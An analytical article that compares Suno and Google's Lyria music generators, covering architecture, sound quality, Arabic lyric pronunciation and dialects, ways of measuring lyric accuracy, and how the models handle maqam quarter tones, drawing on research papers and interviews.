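Shulman makes a reasonable case that using audio tokens helped Suno. A token model can continue a piece by adding more tokens, and Suno chose this method because it wanted complete songs of about three and a half minutes. Shulman says most systems at the time produced 10 or 12 seconds.

Lyria RealTime can play for hours, but it can use only the last ten seconds of audio as context. *Live Music Models* lists this as a limitation because ten seconds is enough for melodies, rhythms and chord progressions, but not for the model to create longer song structures by itself. It could not deliberately repeat a chorus from a minute earlier, because that audio is no longer available to it. Bark, which also predicted tokens, could handle about 13 seconds. Before their public release, Suno's music models produced clips of only 12.5 seconds.

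How much of a song a model can take into account probably matters more than whether it predicts tokens. At Magenta RealTime's 400 tokens a second, a three-minute song is 72,000 tokens long and an eight-minute song is 192,000. If Suno's models can relate a final chorus to the first one, Suno must have found a way to encode audio in fewer tokens, to handle very long sequences, or both, because autoregression alone would not be enough.

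Latent diffusion can also produce full songs. Google's card also covers Lyria 3 Pro, which makes three-minute songs, and Google promised that their verses and choruses would remain consistent throughout. These songs were shorter than Suno's, but they show that latent diffusion did not impose the 30-second limit.

Some of the structure may come from text rather than from the audio model. According to Sequoia Capital's interview, when a user gives Suno only a short description, ordinary language models first write the lyrics and expand the style into more detailed cues. Lyrics that already have two verses and a repeated chorus give the audio model a plan to follow. Google's developer guide, *إنشاء الموسيقى باستخدام Lyria 3.5* ("Generating music with Lyria 3.5"), says that its system's response can also include lyrics and a description of the song's structure, and that users can put timestamps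 in the prompt to lay out the sections.

A token model may have let Suno generate full songs sooner than a diffusion model would have, but Lyria's short clips in February aren't evidence of this.

### Does diffusion explain clean sound?

This part of the explanation has better support, some of it from Suno. In Amplify Partners' *How to Build AI That Creates Music, with Suno CEO, Mikey Shulman* (2025), Shulman gave what he called a cartoon of the two methods, in which autoregression makes beautiful music that sounds poorly recorded and diffusion makes great-sounding elevator music that is a little boring. The 2026 interview includes a blunter admission that, for a long time, anyone could recognise a Suno song within a second by its bad sound. This admission deserves more trust than a promotional claim because it concedes a weakness in the company's own product.

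Alanbatnews' verdicts look much like this cartoon, with Suno ahead on emotion and Lyria on clarity. But Shulman warned that the theory behind it "isn't super well developed", and he was talking about whole families of models, not Lyria 3.

A plausible explanation is that audio tokens lose some detail because each one must match an entry on a fixed list, while latents avoid this rounding. A diffusion model can also correct a passage over many rounds.

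However, the rounding may matter less than it seems. Lyria RealTime's extra network adds detail to each frame, raising the data rate from 4 to 16 kilobits a second, but the developers reported only "a slight bump in audio fidelity". If missing detail were the main cause of poor sound, restoring so much of it should have helped more, although the small network may have predicted the detail badly.

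*Live Music Models* also includes a comparison of token and diffusion models. The researchers generated 47-second instrumental pieces with Magenta RealTime and used an automatic measure of how far the results were, statistically, from real recordings. They took the scores of two older models from the paper that introduced one of them, Stable Audio Open. A lower figure is better:

- Magenta RealTime, which predicts tokens, scored 72.
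- Stable Audio Open, a latent diffusion model, scored 97.
- MusicGen, which also predicts tokens, scored 190.

The best and the worst model shared the same basic method. Stable Audio Open was the best at following the text prompt. These scores make it hard to argue that diffusion must sound cleaner, but they do not prove that tokens sound better, because they come from two teams that each included its own model, and the three models differed in training data and sample rate. A fair comparison would train both kinds of generator at the same size, on the same recordings and with equally good decoders. Only Suno and Google could do this with their own models.

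The most obvious rival explanation is the training recordings, because a model learns hiss and distortion along with the music if its recordings contain them. Suno warns in its notes on Bark that the model's output can range from perfect speech to people arguing at a baseball game "recorded with bad microphones". Google filtered Lyria 3's training data for quality, according to the model card.

Google's researchers found a form of this problem that could particularly affect Arabic music. Their models associated certain genres with a certain recording quality, so naming a genre could make the sound worse. For Lyria RealTime, they trained another small network to adjust each description towards high-quality audio. A model trained on classical Arab song mainly from old broadcasts might similarly add some of the broadcasts' noise when a user asks for that style. Nobody has published a test of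 this for Suno or Lyria 3, but it would be easy to request the same song as modern pop and as a 1950s orchestral piece and compare the background noise.

Developers also adjust their models after the main training. Google used supervised fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback, which rewards outputs that people or an automatic judge prefer. Suno trains its models on preferences it collects from its users on a large scale. If one company's listeners rewarded a moving voice and the other's rewarded a clean mix, the two products would sound increasingly different whatever their architecture.

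### Voices and mixed instruments

Alanbatnews credits Suno's expressive singing to a large database of Arabic songs. Training data is probably a better explanation than audio tokens. 404 Media's *Suno* page quotes the company's admission that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, which would include a lot of Arabic pop.

404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* reported in July 2026 that Suno had collected millions of songs and lyrics from YouTube Music, Deezer, the lyrics site Genius and other sources, according to a hacker who had broken into the company. The report makes the database plausible, but it doesn't count the Arabic songs or show that the database was larger than Google's. The Batch reports that Google licensed the recordings for Lyria 3, but no count of the Arabic ones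 has been published either.

Suno also trained its models on sound other than music. Shulman said in 2024 that realistic vocals were then a particular weakness and suggested that other recordings of human voices could help.

Google and Suno each seem to have worked on their weak point without changing their method. For the later Lyria 3.5, Google (2026) promised more expression and emotion in the singing and better pronunciation. These are Google's claims about its own product, but if they are even partly true, Google improved the voice while keeping latent diffusion. Shulman said Suno's sound had been poor "for the longest time", which implies that it improved while Suno kept autoregression.

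Suno's audio models generate the finished mix as one sound, with no separate tracks for a singer and an oud, and the same token can describe a bit of both. The single mix is a simpler explanation than tokens for the article's complaint that Suno blends voices with instruments. Lyria 3 also produces a single mix, so separating the voice in its songs should be similarly difficult, although cleaner audio would make this easier.

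### Sample rate, bit depth and MP3

Alanbatnews' last technical argument is about Lyria's sample rate and bit depth. The article's figure of 44.1 kHz is correct, and Google's developer page *Lyria 3.5* (2026) gives the same rate for the newer model.

Shulman described Suno as working with sound sampled 48,000 times a second (48 kHz), slightly more than Lyria 3, so Lyria 3's sampling rate gives it no advantage over Suno. He was describing how Suno represents sound, and the figure may not apply to every file that users download. Lyria RealTime, which predicts tokens, also has a codec that works at 48 kHz.

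The difference between the two rates also makes almost no difference to a listener. A recording can hold frequencies up to half its sample rate, so 44.1 kHz covers frequencies up to 22.05 kHz and 48 kHz covers up to 24 kHz. Human hearing ends at around 20 kHz, and lower for most adults.

Neither Google's model page nor its guide gives a bit depth, which is to be expected because the default format is MP3. MP3 is a lossy format, meaning that encoding discards details most people will not notice. CD-standard audio, which is stereo at 44.1 kHz with 16 bits per value, needs 1,411 kilobits a second. An MP3 has at most 320, less than a quarter of that, though a good one can still sound excellent.

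Developers can now avoid this loss with the newer model, Lyria 3.5. It returns MP3 by default, but Google's guide explains how to request WAV, which normally stores the waveform without lossy compression. The guide lists only MP3 for the 30-second Lyria 3 model. WAV cannot restore what the model's own compression has lost, so an oud that has a metallic edge when it leaves the decoder will keep it in either format.

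## Singing Arabic lyrics

A generated song can sound clean and still get the words wrong. To sing a written Arabic line, a model has to supply vowels that the spelling omits, choose a dialect, produce consonants that many languages lack and put the stressed syllables on suitable beats. No published test appears to measure how well Lyria or Suno does any of this in Arabic, so the evidence comes from songs in other languages and from research on spoken Arabic.

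### Vowels that the spelling leaves out

Arabic letters represent consonants and long vowels. Writers can show the short vowels *a*, *i* and *u* with diacritics, small marks above or below the letters. According to *Automatic Restoration of Diacritics for Speech Data Sets* (2023), diacritics also show doubled consonants and the final *n* sound of indefinite nouns in formal Arabic. Proficient readers usually do without the marks because they can infer what is missing from context.

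The three letters k-t-b show how much the marks can change:

| Spelling | Reading | Meaning | Syllables |
|---|---|---|---|
| كتب | Any of the readings below | Depends on the context | 2 or 3 |
| كَتَبَ | *kataba* | he wrote | 3 |
| كُتِبَ | *kutiba* | it was written | 3 |
| كَتَّبَ | *kattaba* | he made someone write | 3 |
| كُتُب | *kutub* | books | 2 |

Context doesn't always show how to pronounce a word written without short vowels. The line كتب اسمي على باب الدار can mean "He wrote my name on the door of the house", with *kataba*, or "My name was written on the door of the house", with *kutiba*. Both readings are correct Arabic, and only the songwriter knows which is intended.

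In speech, a short vowel lasts roughly a tenth of a second. A singer who holds it for two beats at 60 beats a minute stretches it to two seconds, so anyone who knows the song will notice a *u* sung in place of an *a*.

A songwriter can mark only some of the letters in a phrase, which *Learning meters of Arabic and English poems with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) notes is acceptable Arabic. But one mark may not be enough. A *u* on the first letter, كُتب, rules out *kataba* but leaves both *kutiba* and *kutub* possible.

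### Do Lyria and Suno obey the marks?

Companies that sell spoken Arabic voices face the same problem. Telnyx, a voice services vendor, describes a system that checks the text for diacritics and predicts the missing vowels if it finds none. Another approach is to train on more recordings. *More Data, Fewer Diacritics* (2026) compared several Arabic speech models trained with and without the marks and concluded that a larger training set makes the marks less necessary. More recordings may improve a model's guesses, but they can't show which reading of an ambiguous line the songwriter wants.

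Google and Suno don't explain how their products handle Arabic lyrics. Google says in its developer guide that Lyria 3.5 "adapts its vocal style and pronunciation to match the language", and gives a French song as an example. Suno's help index from the v5 period has an entry about using your own lyrics but none about Arabic spelling.

The closest thing to evidence about Suno is a user guide, Whittaker's *Suno v5 Multilingual & English Pronunciation Guide* (2026), which warns that v5's pronunciation fails when a text has more than one valid reading and advises users to remove the ambiguity. If this is right, Suno should often mispronounce Arabic written without diacritics. Adding diacritics might not solve the problem, because a model trained on few examples of them might ignore them. *Do Diacritics Matter?* (Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues, 2026) points out that the use of diacritics varies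 widely between kinds of text.

Converting lyrics to a phonetic form might also help. Gong, Song and colleagues (2026) did this for half of the lyrics in non-Roman scripts when training the open song generator *ACE-Step 1.5*, and they say it improved the pronunciation of rare words. Their examples are Chinese, Japanese and Thai. For Arabic, the conversion would have to supply the missing vowels, and a wrong guess would teach the model a wrong pronunciation.

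A user could try the same trick by typing *kutiba ismi* in Latin letters. This shows the vowels, but ordinary Latin spelling doesn't distinguish the two Arabic sounds written as *t*, or the two written as *s*.

A tester could easily check whether either product sings words as their diacritics indicate. The tester would submit the line about the door ten times with the marks for *kataba* and ten times with the marks for *kutiba*, keeping everything else the same. If the marks have no effect, both sets should contain the same mixture of readings.

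### One letter in three dialects

Diacritics don't tell a singer how to pronounce the letter qaf (ق), as in the word for "heart":

- In formal Arabic it is *qalb*, with a sound like a *k* from further back in the mouth.
- In Cairo it is *'alb*, with a catch in the throat like the one in the middle of "uh-oh".
- In much of the Gulf it is *galb*, with a hard *g*.

A model can't use the Cairo pronunciation of *q* throughout every Egyptian song. Egyptians keep the formal *q* in some words, such as *al-Qahira* (Cairo), and Egyptian singers normally use it when they sing a poem in formal Arabic. Vowels also vary by dialect, so the correct diacritics do too. For example, the formal *yaktubu* ("he writes") becomes *yiktib* in Cairo.

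Speech recognition companies often let customers choose the Arabic dialect. Deepgram's *Nova-3 Model Update* (2026) lists separate codes for Egyptian, Lebanese, Kuwaiti, Moroccan and many other dialects. Google announced its Arabic beta without such a list, so a Gemini user had to describe the dialect in the prompt or change the spelling, such as by writing ألبي for *'albi* ("my heart"). Neither method is certain to work. A model could also mix dialects and sing *qalbi* in the verse and *'albi* in the chorus, which would sound odd even to listeners who accept both.

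### Emphatic and throat consonants

Arabic has several "emphatic" consonants, which speakers produce by pulling back the root of the tongue. They form pairs with plain consonants. *Sayf* means "sword" with a plain *s* and "summer" with an emphatic one, and *tin* means "figs" with a plain *t* and "mud" with an emphatic one. An emphatic consonant also darkens the vowel next to it, so in a song listeners hear part of the difference in the held vowel.

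Two other consonants, ḥa (ح) and ʿayn (ع), come from the throat. Dropping the ʿayn from *ʿamal* ("work") gives *amal* ("hope"). Replacing qaf with an ordinary *k* also changes the meaning, turning *qalb* ("heart") into *kalb* ("dog").

Soundverse's *Breaking Language Barriers with AI Vocals*, a marketing page from another music company, recommends adding "kh" if the AI misses the throaty quality of Arabic. This is poor advice for most of these sounds because *kh* is a separate Arabic consonant. Using it for the ḥ in *ḥubb* ("love"), for example, replaces one mispronunciation with another. Still, the tip suggests that singing models have difficulty with these consonants.

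A lack of training data is a likely reason. Tunee, a platform that offers music models from several developers, gave this explanation when a user complained about Persian pronunciation. Persian uses a version of the Arabic script and, like Arabic, omits most short vowels in writing. There is more recorded pop in Arabic than in Persian, especially from Egypt and Lebanon, so the models may sing those dialects better than others such as Sudanese or Algerian.

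### Fitting the words to the beat

Listeners expect stressed syllables to fall on strong beats. The stress is on the first syllable in *kataba* and on the second in *kitab* ("book"). Stress also depends on dialect. Someone from Beirut stresses the first syllable of *maktaba* ("library"), while someone from Cairo stresses the second. A melody with its strongest beat on the first syllable would suit the Lebanese singer but not the Egyptian.

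Vowel length can also change the meaning. With a long first vowel, *kataba* becomes *kātaba*, "he corresponded with". Singers often lengthen short vowels, and listeners use context to understand the words. This is harder if the model also shortens long vowels.

The missing vowels also affect how many notes a word needs, because كتب has two syllables as *kutub* and three as *kataba*. If a model allots two notes to the word but sings three syllables, it has to squeeze in the extra one. Whittaker warns that long lines make phrasing errors more likely in Suno v5, and a few extra syllables would lengthen a sung Arabic line without changing how it looks on the page.

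### Four parts of vocal quality

Google DeepMind evaluated Lyria 3 on "vocal quality", a term that can cover at least four things:

| Part | What it means | Usual measure | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligible words | A listener can write down the lyrics | Errors in a transcript, or ratings of clarity | The word *bab* disappears behind the drums |
| Correct pronunciation | The vowels, consonants and stress suit the dialect | Native speakers check the singing against marked lyrics | A perfectly clear *kalb* for *qalb* |
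| Natural timbre | The voice sounds human | Listeners' ratings, or software that predicts them | A metallic edge on long notes |
| Expression | The delivery conveys feeling | Listeners' ratings | A lament in a cheerful, even voice |

A singing voice can be strong in expression, clarity or pronunciation without being strong in the others. A gifted foreign singer may be moving and easy to understand but still have an accent, while another voice can pronounce every consonant correctly and still sound robotic.

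*VITA-QinYu* (2026), a paper on a speech model that can also sing, measured most of these separately. Three people rated the model's singing on 100 requests for sound quality, clarity of pronunciation, naturalness and expressiveness. The model did worse on clarity, sound quality and expressiveness than a dedicated singing synthesizer, which had the advantage of receiving the notes in advance. A speech recognizer also transcribed the singing and got about one word in five wrong.

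Ratings like these usually run from 1 to 5, and researchers average them into a "mean opinion score". Automatic measures are cheaper, but they can miss what listeners care about. In *MPEcho* (2026), a study of computer-generated cover songs, listeners seemed to give higher ratings to songs that combined clear lyrics with a faithful melody, and the automatic scores did not fully reflect this. The listening test used only 12 samples.

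### Word error rate on one sung line

Word error rate compares a transcript of the singing with the intended lyrics. It counts wrong words (substitutions, *S*), missing words (deletions, *D*) and extra words (insertions, *I*), and divides the total by the number of words in the lyrics, *N*:

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

The line about the door, *kataba ismi ʿala bab ad-dar*, has five written words. Suppose the transcript reads *ah kataba ismak ʿala ad-dar*. *Ismi* ("my name") has become *ismak* ("your name"), *bab* ("door") is missing, and there is an extra *ah*. The word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 5, or 60%. The *ah* counts as one error, the same as the missing *bab*, even though it may have been a sigh that any listener would enjoy.

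Suppose the songwriter wanted *kataba*, but the model sings *kutiba* and gets everything else right. A recogniser that writes Arabic without diacritics will produce the same five words as the lyrics, so the word error rate is 0% even though the opening verb is wrong.

Many researchers prefer phoneme error rate, which applies the same formula to individual speech sounds. *LeVo* (2025), a paper on a song generator, argues that word and character scores penalize many inaudible errors, and that phoneme scores agree better with human ratings of clarity. For example, *kutiba* differs from *kataba* in two of six phonemes, an error rate of 33%.

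That works only if the phonemes come from the sound. *Muse* (2026), another song-generation paper, transcribes the singing as text, then converts both the transcript and the lyrics to phonemes. If the Arabic has no vowel marks, the converter would receive كتب both times and presumably guess the same vowels, so the comparison would miss the error again. A fair Arabic test needs a person or a reliable recogniser to write down the vowels as sung.

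### Why speech recognisers are poor judges of singing

Recognisers do much better with speech. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), which describes a set of Arabic AI models, used its own recogniser to check three systems that read Arabic aloud. Their word error rates were between 1.4% and 1.6%. These figures may also not count wrong short vowels, but they show that a recogniser can transcribe clear synthetic Arabic.

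Songs are much harder to transcribe, even when the singer is human. *HeartMuLa* (2026), a paper on an open song generator of the same name, tested recognisers on 200 short clips of singing in each of five languages. Whisper-Medium, a version of OpenAI's speech recogniser, got 22% of the words wrong in English and 35% in Spanish. After the researchers trained it further on about 100,000 songs, it still got 19% and 22% wrong. A similar error rate for a generated song could therefore be mostly due to the recogniser.

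*Lyrics Transcription for Humans* (2024) reports that Whisper also leaves out lyrics, sometimes an entire song, and writes generic or irrelevant text instead. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) found that sounds without speech can make Whisper produce made-up text, and that some of the made-up phrases recur often. An oud introduction might therefore lead Whisper to transcribe words that nobody sang.

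Researchers often separate the voice from the instruments before transcribing the lyrics. This can improve recognition, but the separation software leaves artefacts. *Exploiting Music Source Separation for Automatic Lyrics Transcription with Whisper* (2025) found that Whisper missed more words in separated vocals than in the original vocal tracks. If Suno's voices are hard to separate, as Alanbatnews claims, its lyric score could be worse than its singing deserves.

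*Automatic Lyric Transcription for Greek Songs* (2026) sorted 200 errors by its best recogniser and found that in 25.5% of them the recogniser wrote a similar-sounding word with a different meaning, such as "old men" for "hand". Such errors could make a song generator's pronunciation seem better than it is. In a love song, a recogniser may write *qalbi* ("my heart") when the voice sang *kalbi* ("my dog"), because "my heart" is the more likely phrase.

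### Lyric accuracy in recent research

*HeartMuLa* has the most detailed figures for Suno. The researchers gave several generators the same kind of input, lyrics and a description of the style, and measured phoneme error rates with their own recogniser. The last column gives that recogniser's error rate on human singing:

| Language | Suno v5 | Suno v4.5 | HeartMuLa | Recogniser on human singing |
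|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13% | 14% | 9% | 19% of words |
| Spanish | 15% | 31% | 13% | 22% of words |
| Chinese | 23% | 24% | 12% | 11% of characters |
| Japanese | 35% | 29% | 20% | 18% of characters |
| Korean | 38% | 40% | 16% | 10% of characters |

The test did not include Arabic or Lyria, but Suno's accuracy in it depended heavily on the language, with almost three times as many errors in Korean as in English. A weak recogniser probably doesn't explain the gap, since it handled human singing in Korean well. Paying for v5 made little difference in English, helped a lot in Spanish and apparently hurt in Japanese. These results are not enough to predict Suno's accuracy in Arabic, but it would be unwise to assume that its English score carries over.

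HeartMuLa's own scores need more caution because the researchers used their recogniser to filter the training data and also trained the generator to prefer songs with low phoneme error rates. The generator may partly have learned to produce singing that suits that recogniser. The paper says that HeartMuLa had the lowest error rate in every language, but in its Spanish results a commercial rival, MiniMax Music 2.0, had a slightly lower rate of 12%.

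Gong and colleagues reached a different ranking. They tested Chinese and English songs in 20 styles and used their own model to score how well the singing matched the lyrics. Suno v5 came first with 34.2 points, compared with 32.7 for Suno v4.5, 28.6 for HeartMuLa and 26.3 for their own ACE-Step 1.5. Suno's lead is more believable because they had no reason to favour it. They advertise support for more than 50 languages but report results for only these two, and they did not include Lyria in the comparison.

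Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Suno v4.5 had a phoneme error rate of 28% in *DiffRhythm 2* (2025), worse than its English and Chinese results in *HeartMuLa*, but the two teams used different recognisers and songs. The tests can also be small. *LeVo* used 20 sets of lyrics, and *SegTune* (2026) used 15 Mandarin pop songs, with five listeners who each rated nine songs from every system.

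Song length may also affect how intelligible the lyrics are. *SongCraft* (2026) compared 30-second and 90-second songs from the earlier ACE-Step model and found that the longer ones had better melodies but less intelligible lyrics. If other generators behave the same way, Lyria's 30-second limit in February may have made its Arabic easier to understand. A comparison with a full Suno song would then favour Lyria on intelligibility and Suno on melody.

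### Suno's expression and its blended instruments

*HeartMuLa*'s blind listening test gives some support to Alanbatnews's praise for Suno's vocal expression. Nine people rated 20 songs from each of five models, half in English and half in Chinese. Suno v4.5 came first in all seven categories. It scored 78.1 for musicality, which included emotional expressiveness, while the HeartMuLa model came second with 69.6. The margins of error were about three and five points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

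But musicality also included how pleasant the song was, so a good tune could have raised the score of an ordinary singer. The other four models were all open. The result makes it plausible that Suno sings expressively, but it doesn't show whether Suno does so in Arabic or better than Lyria.

The complaint about voices and instruments blending is harder to compare with this test. Listeners rated "harmony", or how well the voice and accompaniment fit together, and gave Suno 75.1 and HeartMuLa 71.1, a difference within the margins of error. A voice that fits the instruments well may please a listener and still be difficult for software to extract. Alanbatnews also reports digital noise, yet Suno's highest score, 79.1, was for fidelity, which covers clear sound and freedom from artefacts. Arabic songs might have more noise than English and Chinese ones, but this would need to be tested.

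*SongBloom* (2025) has a better design for this question. At least ten people with musical expertise rated the sound quality of the voice, the sound quality of the accompaniment and the correctness of the lyrics separately. A similar test of Arabic songs could show whether Suno's problem is the singer, the oud or the mix. All the published scores for Suno are now out of date because v6 replaced the earlier models in September 2026, according to *Suno Guide*.

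### Google's promise of better pronunciation

When Google opened Lyria 3 to developers, it promised "expressive nuance" and clearer vocals. On 29 July 2026, it promised better pronunciation in Lyria 3.5 but gave no error rates and didn't say which languages had improved, so the improvement may apply to English but not Arabic. Music Business Worldwide's *Watch out, Suno* reported the promise but did not test it.

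Developers could check this themselves, since Google's guide includes both the 30-second Lyria 3 model and Lyria 3.5. They could give both models the same Arabic lyrics, with the same diacritics, and ask native speakers to count the wrong vowels and consonants in each model's singing.

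## Quarter tones, maqam and Arab instruments

Alanbatnews says quarter tones and complex rhythms are the musical difficulties for both products, and ends by contrasting "Lyria's tonal accuracy" with Suno's song length. "Tonal accuracy" could mean correct pitches or only a realistic oud sound, and the article gives no measurements of either.

### Maqam Rast, note by note

A maqam (plural *maqamat*) is an Arab melodic mode, which sets a scale and characteristic ways of moving through it. Maqam Rast on C, for example, shares five of its seven notes with C major. The other two, the third and the seventh, each lie roughly halfway between two piano notes, and musicians call them E half-flat and B half-flat.

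Musicians and researchers measure such differences in cents, hundredths of a piano semitone. The distance between two frequencies is

$$\text{cents}=1200\times\log_2\frac{f_2}{f_1}$$

An octave doubles the frequency, and the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1, so an octave has 1,200 cents.

The D above middle C is at 293.7 Hz. The next piano note, E-flat, is at 311.1 Hz, 100 cents above D (a ratio of 1.059). E is at 329.6 Hz, 200 cents above D. The nominal half-flat E is 150 cents above D (a ratio of 1.09), at about 320.2 Hz, which is about 9 Hz from both E-flat and E.

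The table gives the whole scale in equal quarter tones and compares it with tunings from *A Guide to the Maqam Tuning Presets for Ableton Live 12*. Sami Abu Shumays, an Arab violinist, made these tunings by ear for Ableton Live, a music production program.

| Note of Rast on C | Equal quarter tones, cents above C | Frequency | Abu Shumays's tunings, cents above C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 261.6 Hz | 0 |
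| D | 200 | 293.7 Hz | 204 to 209 |
| E half-flat | 350 | 320.2 Hz | 342 to 356 |
| F | 500 | 349.2 Hz | 498 |
| G | 700 | 392.0 Hz | 702 |
| A | 900 | 440.0 Hz | 906 to 911 |
| B half-flat | 1,050 | 479.8 Hz | 1,056 to 1,061 |

Rast also requires a melody to move through these notes in certain ways. The melody typically begins within the first five notes, C to G, and gradually shifts its emphasis from the first to the fifth. It may then move into another fragment that starts on G, such as Hijaz (G, A-flat, B, C) or Nahawand (G, A, B-flat, C), and later return. Each fragment is called a *jins* and has its own mood and stock of phrases. The moves can come in any order, but listeners expect only a limited set of them.

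Some maqamat need no half-flat notes. Nahawand uses the minor scale, Ajam the major scale and Kurd the Phrygian scale, so a pianist can play all three on an ordinary keyboard. A generated song in Nahawand may therefore sound Arab without showing whether the model can produce quarter tones. A reviewer could test this by asking for Rast, or for Bayati, a common maqam whose second note is half-flat.

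### Why an exact quarter tone is a convention

The figure of 350 cents for the third note of Rast comes from dividing the octave into 24 equal steps. Keyboards made for Arabic music mostly use this division, but singers and string players don't follow it exactly. *The Fuzzy Boundaries of Intonation in Maqam* (Abu Shumays, 2009) reports that theorists at the 1932 Cairo Congress of Arab Music tuned a qanun to 24 equal steps and asked musicians to play it, but the musicians found it out of tune and retuned it.

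The oud's design helps to explain which notes vary in pitch. C, D, F, G and A are open strings, which players tune in fourths and fifths. Players have to finger the two half-flats on a neck without frets, and where they place them varies by region. Abu Shumays plays the E half-flat higher in Syrian music than in Egyptian music, and reports that it fell in Egypt over the twentieth century. His lowest and highest versions correspond to about 318.8 and 321.4 Hz, a difference of 14 cents. The note also tends to be lower in Bayati than in Rast. Across every maqam he plays, he has identified at least 12 different notes between his lowest E-flat and his highest E.

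This variation is controlled rather than careless. A company that makes electronic tuners measured his violin playing in 2010 and found that each repeated note stayed within about 2 cents over two hours. He compares regional tuning to a spoken accent because it shows where a musician comes from without changing the tune.

Other measurements differ on where the notes lie. Rabbaa's *Modeling and Measuring of the Oriental Musical Scale* found that oud and violin players performed above the equal quarter-tone values and needed corrections of about 15 cents to match them. Bozkurt's *An Open Research Dataset of the 1932 Cairo Congress of Arab Music* (2025) averaged the pitches of 13 Egyptian and three Iraqi recordings of Rast. The Egyptian third was close to the quarter-tone value of 350 cents, but the Iraqi third apparently was not. Although three recordings are too few to describe a country's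 music, they show that a generator's third could miss 350 cents and still match some performances of Rast.

### Do tokens or latents rule out these notes?

Alanbatnews writes that the products "emulate Eastern scales by balancing digital frequencies to suit the listener's taste". Neither company has described such a step. It is more useful to ask whether the compressed forms of audio that the models work on can represent notes between the piano keys.

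Note-based formats can fail to represent quarter tones. MIDI, the standard way to send notes between electronic instruments, gives each piano key a whole number. E-flat above middle C is 63 and E is 64, so the half-flat E would be 63.5, which doesn't exist. Musicians get around this by bending the pitch or by retuning the whole keyboard, as Abu Shumays did, but a model trained on plain note numbers never receives that information. *Missing Melodies* (Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury, 2024) found that 51% of the music-generation papers it surveyed worked with notes or similar symbols, and argued that this approach fails to capture microtones and ornaments. *Who Gets Heard?* (2025), a paper on fairness in music AI, suggests extending formats such as MIDI to non-Western traditions.

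Audio tokens and latents describe slices of sound and aren't restricted to a list of permitted pitches. Google's SpectroStream codec uses 16 tokens with 1,024 options each for one 40-millisecond frame, which allows 2¹⁶⁰ different descriptions. That is more than enough to represent pitches a few cents apart, though it doesn't prove that the codec represents them well. A codec that pushed every note onto the piano scale would also ruin vibrato and every slide in a pop vocal, and its developers would have noticed. Anyone can check an open codec by encoding an oud recording, decoding it and measuring the half-flat notes before and after.

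The next step, in which the model generates the melody, is the more likely obstacle. If most melodies in its training data go from D to E-flat or E, a token model will assign the half-flat E a low probability, and a diffusion model will tend to remove noise in a way that favours the more common notes. Mehta and colleagues warn that Suno "may round off the microtones to the nearest Western equivalent", but they give no pitch measurements to support this. Rounding the third of Rast upwards would produce the start of a major scale.

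### Half-flat notes from Lyria RealTime

Du, Abdeljaouad and colleagues (2026), in *MazzikaAI*, measured how Google's Lyria RealTime responds to requests for a maqam. Their software tracks what a person plays on a MIDI keyboard and keeps updating a text prompt, from which Lyria RealTime generates an accompaniment. Lyria RealTime is a token model for live music, while Lyria 3 works on latents, so the results don't transfer directly to Lyria 3.

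For Bayati on D, the researchers wrote a prompt that gave the scale with "E-half-flat", named the resting notes, described typical slides and instructed the model to avoid Western major and minor. They ran the same recorded keyboard session through the system three times with this description in the prompt and three times with a phrase of similar length about a Western scale. Each condition produced about 18 minutes of melodic accompaniment.

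They then tracked the melody's pitch in short time slices called frames. With the Bayati description, 22.4% of the frames lay more than 35 cents from the nearest piano note, compared with 14.9% without it. Random pitches would give 30%. Among frames near the second note of the scale, 59.4% fell within 25 cents of the half-flat E with the description, compared with 24.1% without it.

The second result is less impressive than it sounds. The percentages come from 650 frames with the description and 1,530 without it, which means about 386 half-flat frames in the first case and 369 in the second. The melody therefore spent almost the same time on the half-flat E in both conditions, but much less time on E-flat and E with the description. At the usual frame lengths of 10 to 25 milliseconds, 386 frames last less than ten seconds.

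A separate analysis of the sound's energy showed no peak at 150 cents, and Du and colleagues conclude that the model leans towards the quarter tone but does not use it as a stable note of the scale. Even with the description, D was not the strongest note in one of the three runs. The keyboard part came from a blues session, which may have pulled the accompaniment away from Bayati.

Still, the experiment shows that at least one token model, Lyria RealTime, can produce pitches in the half-flat range, and that a detailed prompt changes which notes it produces. A Gemini or Suno user could do the same by writing out the notes of the maqam instead of just naming it.

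### How much Arab music the models learn from

*Music for All* (Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, examined more than a million hours of music in the training datasets that researchers use for music generation. Only 5.7% of the music came from non-Western genres, as the university reports in *Identifying bias in generative music models* (2025). The Middle East accounted for 0.4%, South Asia for 0.9% and Africa for 0.3%.

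*Missing Melodies*, by some of the same researchers, gives the Middle East about 5%, more than ten times as much. The two percentages seem to be shares of different totals. The regional figures in *Missing Melodies* add up to only about 11,500 hours, 570 of them Middle Eastern, so they can't cover the million hours in the paper's genre figures. Neither percentage describes the training data of Suno or Lyria 3, because the companies used their own collections. Suno has admitted using nearly all decent music files on the open internet, which suggests that it had far more Arab music than the research datasets do.

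At 0.4%, a million hours of music would include 4,000 hours of Middle Eastern music, more than most people will ever hear. But the number of hours doesn't show whether much of it is pop in maqamat that fit the piano, or whether it has the captions the model needs to connect the word "Rast" with the right recordings.

*Music for All* also tested whether two existing models could learn new styles through adapters, small extra networks that developers attach to a trained model and train on new material. The models were MusicGen, which predicts tokens, and Mustango, which uses latent diffusion. The adapters had only 0.1% as many adjustable values as the models. The new styles were Hindustani classical music, with nearly 18 hours of training recordings, and Turkish makam, a relative of Arab maqam, with more than 97 hours.

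The researchers compared the output with real recordings using automatic measures, on which the adapted Mustango did best in seven of eight cases. People familiar with the two styles then judged the music for recall, analysis and creativity:

| Model | Hindustani classical | Turkish makam |
|---|---|---|
| Mustango (latent diffusion) | Improved by 8%, especially in melody | Got worse, with less creativity |
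| MusicGen (tokens) | Minor or inconsistent gains | Improved by 4% |

Mehta adds that the adapted models got worse at Western music, as if they were forgetting what they had learned. The university, MBZUAI, concludes that developers need to fix the imbalance in the training data itself.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment only partly supports it. Makam had more than five times as much new material as Hindustani music but gained less from it, so the quantity of recordings can't be the whole explanation. The adapters may be too small to teach a model a new system of pitches. The results do make it hard to credit either design with an advantage, since each model did better in a different style.

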